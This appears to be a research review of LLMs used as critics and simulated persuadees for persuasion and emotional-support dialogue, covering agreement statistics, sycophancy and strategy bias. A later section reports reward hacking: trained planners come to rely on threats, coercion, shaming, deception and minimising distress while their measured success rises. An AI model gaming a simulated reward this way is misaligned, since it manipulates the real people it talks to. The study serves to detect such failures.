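This is a fairer test, but 84% is less impressive than it sounds because "at least as well" includes ties, and two judges who pick the same argument always tie. The published agreement rates let us estimate what other judges would score on this test.

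| Judge | Sides with the majority | At least as good as the removed reader |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 50% | about 67% |
| Another reader | 65% | about 78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 72% | 84% |
| A judge that always picks the majority's choice | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5 mini therefore looks slightly better than an ordinary reader at predicting what most readers will prefer, at least for arguments about plastics. Its predictions are far from perfect, but perfection is not a reasonable expectation when readers disagree this much.

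The size of the model's preference between two arguments is a weak indicator of how clear the difference is to people. GPT-5 mini matched the majority of readers in 12 of the 16 pairs that its own ranking had placed far apart, and in 12 of the 17 it had placed close together. On the far-apart pairs, 69% of readers sided with the majority, compared with 67% on the close ones.

Length also played a large part in the rankings. The number of characters alone accounted for 48% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's scores for the plastics arguments, and 63% of the variation in Claude Haiku 4.5's scores for arguments about a meat tax. Longer arguments may contain more good reasons, but a system that uses such a critic to choose replies will tend to send long ones.

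The readers said which text was more persuasive. Nobody measured whether they thought any differently about plastics afterwards.

### Did the reply change a mind?

Evidence about real changes of mind comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster gives it a "delta". The label therefore comes from the person the reply was trying to persuade, who actually held the opinion.

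Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models on this forum. From 2,262 posts they built 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but only one earned a delta directly. They excluded deltas that came only after further discussion. Each model played the poster, read one reply at a time, and answered whether it had changed its view. The prompt counted a substantial adjustment as a change, even if the model didn't completely abandon its opinion.

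Kappa between the models and the posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. With balanced pairs, these figures translate directly into error rates. Half the replies earned a delta. If a model says yes to a share y of all replies, chance agreement is

pₑ = 0.5 × y + 0.5 × (1 − y) = 0.5

whatever y is. Kappa is then 2pₒ − 1, and the share of wrong verdicts is (1 − κ) / 2. That gives 46% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for GPT-5.5, where a coin toss would give 50%.

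The models had similar error rates but made different kinds of errors. GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 72B and GLM-4.7 were resistant, meaning that they more often rejected a reply that had worked than accepted one that had failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen2.5 32B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 were receptive, meaning that they more often accepted a reply that had failed. MiniMax-M2.5 made both errors equally often, but it changed many of its answers when Chen and colleagues ran it again. The acceptance rates in this table are calculated from the published errors.

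| Model | Accepted replies that earned a delta | Accepted replies that didn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 11 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 13 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 9 points |

In Chen and colleagues' data, the small differences in the last column show that no model in the table is good at telling successful replies from unsuccessful ones. The large differences between the rows show that the measured success rate also depends heavily on which model plays the persuadee. Gemini would classify 80% of the same replies as persuasive and GLM 33%, when the true figure is 50% by construction. This is a serious concern for any system that relies on a simulated listener's answers, as GDP-Zero does.

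Using several models would have limited benefit. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 (GLM and Gemini) to 0.55, and even the lowest value was higher than the kappa between any model and the posters. The models seem to judge persuasiveness in similar ways, so a vote among them would mostly reproduce those shared judgments.

The labels have faults as well. A poster who ignores a reply may not have read it, or may have changed their mind later in the same exchange. The models also received no information about the poster beyond the post. Even a perceptive human would misjudge many of these replies, but Chen and colleagues did not have people attempt the task.

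### What the models misjudge

Chen and colleagues ran two regressions to find which features of a reply were associated with success, one on the posters' deltas and one on the eight models' combined verdicts. An odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of a feature were accepted more often, and a ratio below 1 means they were accepted less often.

| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
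|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Novelty (few words in common with the post) | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Posters and models both favoured long replies with links. They disagreed most clearly about novelty. Posters more often gave deltas to replies that brought in something new, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the post's vocabulary. A critic with this preference would steer a persuader towards repeating the other person's terms, when a new angle would be more likely to persuade them.

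Chen and colleagues also describe the models as more responsive to formatting than people, but the table doesn't support this. The odds ratios for lists are almost the same for models and people. Only the models' ratio is statistically significant, and their regression had eight times as many verdicts.

Similar caution applies to two of their findings about the original posts, that posters and models were both harder to persuade when the post was long (odds ratios of 0.95 and 0.83). Every post in the data comes with one successful and one unsuccessful reply, so half the replies persuaded the poster, whether the post was long or short. The slight effect for posters must therefore come from how the regression adjusts for the other features. The models were in fact harder to persuade after long posts, which in this dataset can only cause errors.

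Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label each reply for appeals to reason, to emotion, and to credibility, such as personal experience or expertise. Its kappa was 0.57 with one human annotator and 0.74 with another, while the two annotators' kappa with each other was 0.66. A model can apparently identify the kind of appeal a reply makes about as well as a person can, even though models are poor at judging whether the appeal worked.

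Replies that used only emotion succeeded 42% of the time with posters but only 24% of the time with the models. These replies make up 1% of the data, or about 60 replies, so the 95% interval for the posters' rate is roughly 30% to 54%. The models' rate is below that range, so the models probably undervalue purely emotional appeals. Posters weren't especially receptive to these appeals either, since 42% is below the 50% average.

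The evidence that models overvalue credibility is more mixed. Replies combining all three appeals persuaded 57% of posters and 66% of simulated ones. But replies relying on credibility alone persuaded about the same share of both, 31% and 30%, though there were only about a dozen such replies. The models may instead overvalue the combination, or some other quality of the replies that use all three appeals.

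### Playing the poster or watching

Chen and colleagues then had each model act as an outside observer, rather than as the poster, and predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. They kept the rest of the prompt nearly the same.

All eight models became more sceptical, and even the receptive ones now rejected far too many successful replies. Gemini changed most.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Accepted replies that earned a delta | Accepted replies that didn't | Difference |
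|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the poster | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Observing | 24% | 17% | 6 points |

The critic gave the same verdict in both roles for only 41% of replies. The new role mostly moved its threshold and made it no better at telling the two kinds of reply apart.

Chen and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is talking to them. A model playing the poster treats the argument as addressed to it and agrees. A model acting as an observer is under less pressure to agree. People usually make the opposite error and think others are more easily influenced than they are themselves.

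Acceptance fell more for replies that appealed to reason (24 to 26 points) than for the others (14 to 20 points), so changing the role could also change which strategies appear to work best. For most textual features, the observers' preferences were closer to the posters' than before. This is a modest argument for using an observer, as long as its success rate is not taken literally.

The same messages could therefore receive very different success rates depending on whether a system uses the simulated persuadee's own answer or an outside judge.

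### Choosing between two replies

A critic that is too easily convinced can still be useful for selection if it prefers the right reply. Because Chen and colleagues collected separate yes-or-no verdicts, their study is only indirect evidence about this. If a system sends the reply that gets a yes, and tosses a coin when both replies get the same verdict, its chance of picking the successful one is

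0.5 + (acceptance of successful replies − acceptance of unsuccessful replies) / 2

For GPT-5.5, whose kappa of 0.178 equals the difference in acceptance, this gives 59%. But a yes-or-no verdict discards information. Gemini accepted most replies, and a finer score might have shown which of them it rated higher.

*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on another set of pairs from the same forum. Each pair again has one argument that earned a delta and one from the same discussion that didn't, but here the two arguments were matched for similar wording. The test set has 807 pairs, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of a little over three points. The ranges cover up to five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3.

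| Method | Picked the winning argument |
|---|---|
| Compare the two directly, in random order | 56–60% |
| Score each from 1 to 10, without the original post | 54–57% |
| Score each from 1 to 10, with the original post | 59–62% |
| Average six scores, each after analysing one strategy | 61–63% |
| Give those six scores to a small trained classifier | 61–65% |

Finer scores and direct comparisons therefore help, but not much. The best result was 64.5%, from o3's scores and the trained classifier. The discussions had been public for years before these models existed, so some models' training data may have included the outcomes. If so, the true figures are even lower.

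In direct comparisons, the models' choices depended strongly on the order of the arguments. They picked the winning argument 78% to 85% of the time when it came second, but only 31% to 38% of the time when it came first. Labruna and colleagues therefore switched from comparisons to separate scores. That may have been premature, because their comparison prompt left out the original post. Without the post, three of the four models they tested both ways did better with comparisons than with scores. The most obvious next experiment would be to include the post and ask for comparisons in both orders.

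Labruna and colleagues credit the better results to reasoning about persuasion strategies. The model analyses each message for one strategy at a time, such as simplifying a problem or attacking someone's reputation, and gives a score after each analysis. But the prompt has the model score how persuasive the message is, not how strongly it uses the strategy. The six scores may therefore be six attempts at the same judgement, and averaging several attempts usually reduces noise. In every model, all six scores, including the one for distracting the reader from the topic, were on average higher for winning arguments, though the differences were small (0.1 to 0.5 points on the ten-point scale).

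Whether 60% is poor depends partly on how well people would do, and neither study has a human baseline for these pairs. Labruna and colleagues cite Rescala and colleagues (2024), who found language models competitive with people at recognising convincing arguments. So the models may not be much worse than an outside human reader. But matching that reader would be of little help to a system that needs to know what will persuade one particular person, because a human onlooker would be a weak critic too.

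### Predicting donations and opinion ratings

PersuasionForGood offers a firmer measure of persuasion than a delta, because the persuadee gives up money. Labruna and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B and o3 predict the donation from a conversation with the persuadee's messages removed, so that the models couldn't just read the answer. The models often refused on ethical grounds until the prompt explained that the data came from a charity project.

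One version of the prompt said that donations ranged from $0 to $700 but that people usually gave around $2. The $700 figure comes from the dataset and is probably an error, since the persuadees were giving away part of a small payment. A second version dropped the range and kept the hint about $2.

| Predictor | Average error with the range | Average error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | $68.43 | $18.47 |
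| o3 | $61.02 | $16.18 |

Mentioning an irrelevant maximum raised the error almost fourfold, even though the same sentence stated the typical donation. Even without the range, an average error of $16 is far too large for donations of about $2, and a few wild guesses probably account for most of it. The root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight, was $98 for o3. Four or five guesses in the hundreds of dollars could produce both figures.

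Labruna and colleagues also trained a small network on the strategy scores, which cut the average error to $2.48. This is a strong improvement on guesses of hundreds of dollars, as they say, but the network learned only roughly how much people give, not who gives more. Its R², the share of the variation in donations that its predictions explain, was −0.19, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by guessing the average donation every time.

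The models had to predict the donation from the persuader's messages alone, and some people would have given whatever the persuader said. A goal critic normally reads both sides of the conversation, so the experiment doesn't prove that a critic can't recognise a likely donor. It is better evidence against a rating critic that scores only the persuader's messages and whose score is used to predict donations.

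The third test used data from a 2024 Anthropic study of persuasion. Readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it written by a person or a language model, and rated their agreement again. Labruna and colleagues had models predict the second rating from the claim, the argument and the first rating.

| Predictor | Exact rating | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
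| Gemma 3 12B | 20% | 1.53 | −0.01 |
| o3 | 38% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Network trained on strategy scores | 46% | 0.63 | 0.81 |

(The first two rows use the better of two prompts.) The network's inputs include the first rating, which may explain much of why its R² of 0.81 looks so much better than the donation results. Someone who strongly agrees before reading an argument will usually still agree afterwards, so a rule that simply repeated the first rating might score well without using the argument. Labruna and colleagues compared their network only with the prompted models, so it is unclear how much of the 0.81 comes from the argument. Predicting the change in the rating would have been a much more informative test.

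With the first version of the prompt, the models also nearly always predicted that agreement would rise, however weak the argument was. Labruna and colleagues had to add to the prompt that the new rating could be lower as well as higher. For o3, this reduced the average error only from 0.74 to 0.73.

Anthropic's researchers also tried using a model to score persuasiveness directly. Kowal and colleagues list that study among several that had limited success in getting models to judge persuasiveness as people do.

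### A stricter judge of success

If models are too easily persuaded, researchers can make both the persuadee and the judge more demanding. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) does this with 1,000 simulated people who hold mistaken beliefs about 200 topics. Each has had experiences that make the mistake seem plausible and is disposed to defend it. To count as persuaded, the simulated person must explicitly accept the correction, with no unmet conditions, and must intend to correct the false claim if they have repeated it to others.

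In one conversation, Arlene suspects that the broadcaster CNBC published a headline and then removed it. She once worked in an office where draft wording disappeared from the official record. After seven rounds she agrees to tell people that CNBC denies the headline, but she keeps her own theory and ends with "We're good, then." The judge records a rejection. A judge that accepted "clear interest" or general agreement, like those in some of the systems described earlier, might well have recorded a success.

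Zhuang and colleagues ran the same persuasion methods on their own benchmark and on CToMPersu, an older benchmark that gives each persuadee only a set of beliefs and desires. These are the results for the most successful method.

| Model playing the persuadee and the judge | CToMPersu | A Thousand Faces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 92% | 37% |
| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 49% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 81% | 10% |

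The lower rates leave more room to tell good persuaders from bad ones, but they don't show that the stricter judge is more accurate. The two benchmarks use different persuadees, targets and definitions of success. The same model also plays the persuadee and the judge in each row, so Qwen's 10% could mean that it is hard to persuade, a strict judge or both. Three computer-science students rated how recognisable the persuadees' reasons were in 400 of the dialogues, but they did not rate whether the success verdicts were right.

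Zhuang and colleagues separated the two roles in another experiment. They stopped the conversations at 3,000 points, had three models each write the persuadee's next reply three times, and used DeepSeek to judge all 27,000 replies. Any two models agreed on whether the persuadee accepted in 89% to 96% of cases. Most of that agreement is chance, because the simulated persuadees accepted only 2% to 9% of the time, and kappa was between 0.06 and 0.16. Repeated runs of the same model at the same point had a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.40. When DeepSeek's version of a person accepted the correction, GPT-5 nano's version, given the same conversation, accepted it only about 7% of the time.

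## Training a system on a critic's scores

A system trained on a critic's scores learns the critic's preferences and keeps them after the critic is removed, whereas a critic that only picks between candidate replies can affect only the replies it judges. PPDPP learned to choose strategies from a critic's scores, and later methods also use such scores to train the language model that writes the replies.

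### From scores to training pairs

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) built the training data for *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* almost entirely from a model's judgements. They started with 100 dialogues from ExTES, a set of emotional-support conversations that ChatGPT wrote and people checked. GPT-4o mini then played the seeker, the supporter and two critics, one for strategies and one for replies.

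Before each reply, the strategy critic scores eight strategies from 1 to 10 for how well they would suit the moment, although the prompt gives a scale from 0 to 10. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and each extra point multiplies a strategy's odds by about 2.7. With only three strategies, scores of 9, 8 and 6 would become probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. The prompt also includes an instruction not to choose Collaborative Planning every time, presumably because the model kept doing so. The critic may also have unnoticed biases toward other strategies, which this instruction doesn't address.

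The reply critic rates each reply from 0 to 4 on empathy (E), information (I), human-likeness (H) and strategy (S). The reward is

R = (E + I + H + 7 × S) / 10 − 3

| | E | I | H | S | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | (8 + 28) / 10 − 3 = 0.6 |
| Reply B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | (12 + 21) / 10 − 3 = 0.3 |

The cutoff for a good reply is 0.5, so A passes and B fails, even though B has the higher rating on three of the four qualities. A reply rated 3 for strategy fails whatever its other ratings are.

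The wording of the strategy scale is therefore very important, but it doesn't fit the task. A 4 requires "numerous" well-chosen strategies, while fewer than five excellent ones earn a 3. But the supporter writes each reply from one strategy, usually in fewer than 25 words. Read literally, the scale would give such a reply at most a 3, which is a failing score. The process still produced 3,113 preferred replies, so GPT-4o mini can't have followed the scale literally, and it is unclear how it decided which replies earned a 4.

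The search for good replies works much like GDP-Zero's, except that the strategy critic supplies the probabilities and each value is the average reward over the next few simulated turns. A reply's running average, Q, can therefore be high partly because of the turns that followed it.

Zhao and colleagues kept finished conversations in which every supporter reply had a Q above 0.5. They paired each of these replies with the alternatives at the same point in the conversation that had a Q below 0.5. The size of the gap did not matter, so replies with 0.51 and 0.49 could form a pair just as replies with 0.9 and −1 could. This process expanded the 100 dialogues to 423, with 8,157 rejected replies paired with the preferred ones.

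The last step is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β log r₁ − β log r₂)

Here r₁ is the preferred reply's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model, and r₂ is the same ratio for the rejected reply. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes in probability affect the loss. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the preferred reply's probability and halves the rejected reply's, a β of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.63. The critic's scores don't appear in the formula, so a doubtful preference counts as much as an obvious one.

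### Do people agree with the pairs?

Three crowd workers compared the two replies in 100 of the pairs. Ties account for the remaining judgements.

| Quality | Preferred reply better | Rejected reply better | Kappa among workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 60.67% | 15.00% | 0.67 |
| Empathy | 46.33% | 32.67% | 0.61 |
| Information | 42.34% | 27.33% | 0.55 |
| Human-likeness | 41.67% | 21.33% | 0.49 |

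Leaving out ties, the workers agreed with the critic's choice 80% of the time on strategy but only 59% of the time on empathy. Guessing would give 50%. The critic can therefore find better strategies, at least by crowd workers' standards. Zhao and colleagues conclude that its scoring is reliable, but that seems too strong when 39% of the strategy judgements were ties or went against the critic.

Empathy makes up only a tenth of the reward, so the empathy result doesn't prove that the critic misjudges empathy. The critic may have scored the rejected reply higher on empathy and still preferred the other for its strategy. But the model is trained only on the critic's overall preference, which in about a third of the empathy judgements favoured the reply people found less empathetic.

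In one published pair, a seeker who is separating from her husband asks how to start healing. The preferred reply has 73 words of encouragement and general advice, such as spending time with loved ones and considering a therapist. A rejected reply offers to break things down together and asks what small step she could take this week. She asked for advice, so the critic's choice is defensible, but I doubt most counsellors would want a system to learn that preference as a rule.

 

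Length may have influenced the training too. Preferred replies average 29 words and rejected ones 23, partly because the preferred set includes ExTES's original replies, which were written without a 25-word guideline. The model could learn to write longer replies as well as to choose better strategies.

Crowd workers still preferred the model trained with the critic to one that had only imitated good replies, by 62% to 19% on overall satisfaction. To test what the critic contributed, Zhao and colleagues also trained models on pairs whose rejected reply used a randomly chosen strategy. The figures for this second comparison are F1 scores for matching the reference strategies.

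| Model | Imitation only | Random rejections | Critic's rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3 | 31.8 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.5 | 22.9 | 23.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.4 | 29.9 | 35.8 |

The critic's choices clearly helped Llama and Gemma. For Qwen, random rejections gave most of the benefit.

### Rewards that look several turns ahead

Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, reward a reply for the conversation that follows it. Their method, RLFF-ESC, has no list of strategies. It writes several replies, simulates the rest of the conversation after each, and calculates

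reward = (critic's final score + 1 / number of turns) / 2

A reply that leads to a final score of 0.6 after two turns gets a reward of 0.55, while one that leads to the same score after five turns gets 0.40. This reward favours short conversations, as does PPDPP's penalty for each extra turn.

A small model then learns to predict whether a reply's reward will pass a threshold, and the supporter is trained on its predictions. On ESConv, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's success rate from 26.5% to 41.5%, with GPT-4o as both seeker and critic. How verdicts are converted into rewards can matter as much as the verdicts themselves. An untrained reward model lowered the success rate to 18.5%, and one trained to rank replies left it almost unchanged at 26.9%.

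Three annotators with backgrounds in psychology also preferred RLFF-ESC to all eight rivals, including ICL-AIF by 74% to 26%. This is good evidence that readers find its replies better, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether seekers' distress changed.

### Measuring a preference for a few strategies

A system can raise its success rate by learning when to use each strategy, or by finding one that the simulated user and critic nearly always reward. In *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of preference bias, the tendency to favour particular strategies. According to *SweetieChat* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), they found that language models favour offering hope, reassurance and suggestions, and so tend to rush towards solutions.

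The measure treats each choice as a contest. If the situation calls for Question and the model chooses Reassurance, then Reassurance beats Question. The Bradley-Terry model, which can also rank chess players from their results, gives each strategy a strength p. Strategy i beats strategy j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). With the strengths scaled to average 1, the bias is their standard deviation:

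B = √(Σ(pᵢ − 1)² / n)

where n is the number of strategies. B is 0 if no strategy has an advantage. With eight strategies its maximum is √7, or about 2.65, when one strategy has all the strength.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, combine this with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of variety:

E = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

where qᵢ is the share of turns on which the planner uses strategy i. Four equally common strategies give an entropy of 2, and a single strategy gives 0. Entropy doesn't depend on which strategy was suitable, so a planner can score well by choosing at random. (Huang and colleagues do not specify the logarithm's base. Base 2 seems likeliest, because their highest value would otherwise require about 60 strategies.)

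They tested four planners on bargaining, emotional support and persuasion: PPDPP, GDP-Zero, DPDP, and TRIP, which infers what the user is thinking and is likely to do next. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1. In the first row, GPT-4.1 is simply prompted to pick a strategy.

| Planner | Bias: bargaining | Bias: support | Bias: persuasion | Entropy: bargaining | Entropy: support | Entropy: persuasion |
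|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.22 | 1.38 | 1.02 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 2.08 |
| PPDPP | 1.64 | 1.61 | 2.92 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| TRIP | 2.51 | 1.80 | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.57 | 0.61 | 1.91 |
| DPDP | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.20 | 1.48 | 1.04 | 1.94 |

The most extreme case is PPDPP in persuasion, where the entropy of strategy choices is 0.26 instead of 2.08. A planner would get 0.26 by using one strategy on about 96% of turns and a second on the rest. A persuader that does this hardly responds to what the other person writes.

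In emotional support, PPDPP's entropy with GPT-4.1 is barely lower than the prompted model's, but the prompted model's choices were already narrow. Their entropy is 1.32, less than half the figure of about 2.86 for human supporters, calculated from the shares of the eight strategies in ESConv. Training therefore isn't the only cause of narrow choices, though it made them much narrower with Llama 70B, where PPDPP's entropy was 0.74 and the prompted model's was 1.85.

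GDP-Zero and DPDP search during the conversation, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this protects them from extreme bias. In emotional support, both have lower bias than the prompted model with all three language models tested. But with GPT-4.1, GDP-Zero has by far the lowest entropy on that task. It seems to make fewer one-sided mistakes while using fewer strategies, so whether search keeps a planner flexible depends on whether flexibility is measured by bias or entropy.

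### The simulated user matters more than the critic

To find where the preferences come from, Huang and colleagues tried GPT-4.1, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B as the system, the user and the critic, in all 27 combinations. They ran each combination with four planners on three tasks, for a total of 324 experiments.

A convergence score measures how similar the planners' resulting mixes of strategies are, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). If one planner uses Question 80% of the time and Suggestions 20%, and another does the reverse, the score is 0.72. For the score to fall to 0.2, the opposite splits have to be about 97% to 3%.

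| Role whose model changed | Convergence |
|---|---|
| User, in bargaining | 0.2–0.4 |
| User, in emotional support | 0.1–0.3 |
| System, typically | 0.5–0.7 |
| Critic, in persuasion | 0.4 |
| Critic, in emotional support | 0.8 |

A planner learns what works on its particular simulated user, so changing that user can produce a planner that behaves almost entirely differently. This fits the finding on Reddit arguments that models playing the same poster accepted from about a third to four fifths of the same replies.

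Huang and colleagues' explanation conflicts with their figures for the critic. They write that critics agree more in persuasion, where a donation is a clear result, than in emotional support, where progress is subjective. That is plausible, but scores of 0.4 in persuasion and 0.8 in emotional support mean that changing the critic mattered more in persuasion. They may have swapped the two numbers. Even then, the critic's score in emotional support would be 0.4, still above the user's 0.1 to 0.3, so the user would still have the stronger influence.

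Convergence also doesn't measure bias itself, because planners trained with two different simulated users could favour opposite strategies and be equally narrow. The experiments show that the user model strongly affects which strategies a planner prefers, but they don't show that it causes most of the narrowing.

### Do varied personas help?

Huang and colleagues report that training with simulated users who had different personalities and ways of making decisions often made the bias worse. They suggest that a persona makes a user more predictable. If a "logical" user always responds to evidence, the planner can learn to present evidence every time.

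Bias rose in all 36 combinations of planner, model and task, by 0.28 on average. The largest increase, from 1.20 to 2.17, was for GDP-Zero with GPT-4.1 in emotional support. In the text, Huang and colleagues attribute this increase to PPDPP, whose bias rose by only 0.05. But they also report that the differences are not statistically significant, which undermines their claim that personas do harm.

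Bias increased in all 36 comparisons, but the comparisons share models and personas, so they aren't independent. If they were, and personas made no difference, this result would happen about once in 69 billion tries, a figure that greatly overstates the evidence here. A test of the overall pattern would be more informative than the reported result. For now, the study gives good reason to doubt that these personas reduce bias, and weaker reason to think they increase it.

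### When improper strategies are available

Narrowness would matter less if the favoured strategies were always good ones. Huang and colleagues therefore added improper strategies to the planners' options:

- in bargaining, threats, aggressive demands and subjective criticism
- in emotional support, minimising the problem, interrupting, confronting and directing
- in persuasion, asking too often, coercion, shaming and deception

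Over ten rounds of training with GPT-4.1 as the simulation model, two planners increasingly used improper strategies, and their measured success generally rose. Success normally rises during training, so this alone doesn't show that the improper strategies caused the gain. But Huang and colleagues also report that planners that relied on threats in bargaining, or on directing and minimising in emotional support, tended to succeed more than planners that used proper strategies.

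Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, suppose a simulated seeker reports relief in 50% of conversations when the system asks patient questions, and in 70% when it says "it's not that bad". Training will favour minimising the seeker's problem, and the measured success rate will rise to 70%, even if real seekers would feel dismissed.

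In one published example, a buyer haggles over a sofa and loveseat. The seller comes down from $550 to $420 as the buyer calls the style bulky, warns that the seller may end up paying movers, and finally offers "$420 right now or no deal". A goal critic would be right to record a deal here. But the simulated seller gives way too easily, and the critic doesn't judge how the buyer got the price. Detecting deals more accurately would fix neither problem.

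The labels are also debatable. Huang and colleagues classify an ultimatum over a used sofa as a threat, although it is fairly ordinary haggling. Confronting a seeker can be harmful, but ESC-Judge gives credit for gentle challenges. The buyer's claim that similar sets recently sold for around $430 counts as the acceptable strategy "Inform", although a language model with no access to sales records probably invented the figure. Counting improper labels can therefore miss deception and overstate the harm in blunt bargaining.

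The study shows that the success rate is a poor safeguard, since a planner can become more manipulative while appearing to improve. No real users took part, so the study doesn't measure harm to people.

### What might reduce the problem

Huang and colleagues propose penalising planners for relying on a few strategies, training simulated users to resist exploitation, and involving people in the checks. They did not test these ideas. A penalty for repetition might backfire, because a planner could avoid it by alternating between shaming and deception. Removing improper strategies from the list a planner can choose from is a simpler first step, but it can't protect a system like RLFF-ESC, which has no such list.

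There is more evidence for training on contrasts between good and bad replies. Zhao and colleagues measured the same preference bias in their models.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation only | Random rejections | Critic's rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.18 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.19 | 2.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.33 | 1.55 | 1.22 | 1.23 |

Imitation alone pushed Llama's bias to its maximum, and using the critic's rejections prevented this. So training on a critic's scores doesn't have to make a system narrower. However, the improvement over the untrained models is small for Llama and Gemma, and bias rose to 1.54 when the researchers trained all of Gemma's parameters instead of a small added set.

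Another approach is to make the simulated user more realistic. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) track the simulated user's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, and limit how far each message can change them. These users responded more as arguments or offers got stronger on all three tasks, according to a model judge. Ma and colleagues then used the simulated users to train Qwen3 14B with a method called CSTPO.

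The planner still came to favour some strategies, but its choices shifted much less than PPDPP's did in persuasion. Gentle, supportive strategies rose from 43% to 54% of its choices in emotional support, and strategies that push for a donation rose from 26% to 34% in persuasion. Donation success rose only from 42% to 46% in 100 test cases, which could easily be due to chance.

People and the critic also disagreed about what had improved. Five graduate students compared CSTPO with ProCoT, a prompting method that used GPT-5.5 here. The critic's scores run from 0 to 4.

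| | CSTPO | ProCoT | People preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic: improvement in emotion | 2.31 | 2.49 | CSTPO, for comforting |
| Critic: feasible action plan | 2.68 | 2.43 | ProCoT, for suggestions |

The questions were not identical, since a feasible plan can still be a dull suggestion, but in both rows the critic's scores were higher for the system that people liked less. Nearly all of CSTPO's measured gain from reinforcement learning in emotional support came from the action-plan score, so the success measure is a misleading guide to the system's strengths.

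*Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues*, by He, Liao and colleagues, presents LDPP, a system trained without a simulated user. LDPP learns from recorded dialogues, and ChatGPT scores the state of the conversation after each turn. Some of the dialogues are also synthetic, because ChatGPT generated the emotional-support dataset ExTES and the researchers used ChatGPT to expand a set of 817 persuasion dialogues to 5,579.

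People preferred LDPP to PPDPP overall, by 68% to 10% in emotional support and 48% to 22% in persuasion. But LDPP rarely asks seekers for details and quickly moves on to suggestions. It lost to a model that was only fine-tuned on identifying the problem, by 6% to 32%. Quick suggestions could raise the success rate while making the experience worse, as He and colleagues note. Removing the simulator therefore does not remove any preferences the critic has.

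Human labels could correct those preferences more directly. In *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 20 trained annotators checked a model's reasoning about the seeker and compared its replies with existing ones. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.69 for the reasoning and 0.56 for the replies, after the researchers dropped replies on which no two annotators agreed. A reward model learns from these labels and gives 0.5 points for each of three correct reasoning steps, 0.5 for a reply at least as good as the reference, and 1 for the right format. It also reduces the reward for replies that resemble earlier ones or other candidates.

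Wang and colleagues report better empathy without a loss of variety. Their design has two separate protections, a standard supplied by people and a smaller reward for repetition. However, the reward for correct reasoning can be three times the reward for a good reply, so a system could get most of the total by analysing the seeker well and then answering badly.

*Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's bias toward certain strategies to gaps in its knowledge of how to choose them. The paper's reward combines accuracy with a measure of confidence, and its form depends on whether the situation falls within what the model knows. This could discourage a model from defaulting to reassurance whenever it is unsure, though measuring accuracy still requires deciding which strategies are right.

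Human supporters' choices of strategy are one possible standard. Ye and colleagues trained a model to imitate the strategies in ESConv and used it to guide new simulated conversations. The variety of strategies in these conversations, measured by entropy, was about 2.74, close to the human 2.86, although reassurance rose from 15% to 25% of supporter messages. Imitation preserved most of the variety in this study but pushed Llama to maximum bias in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so the examples and the training method both seem to matter.

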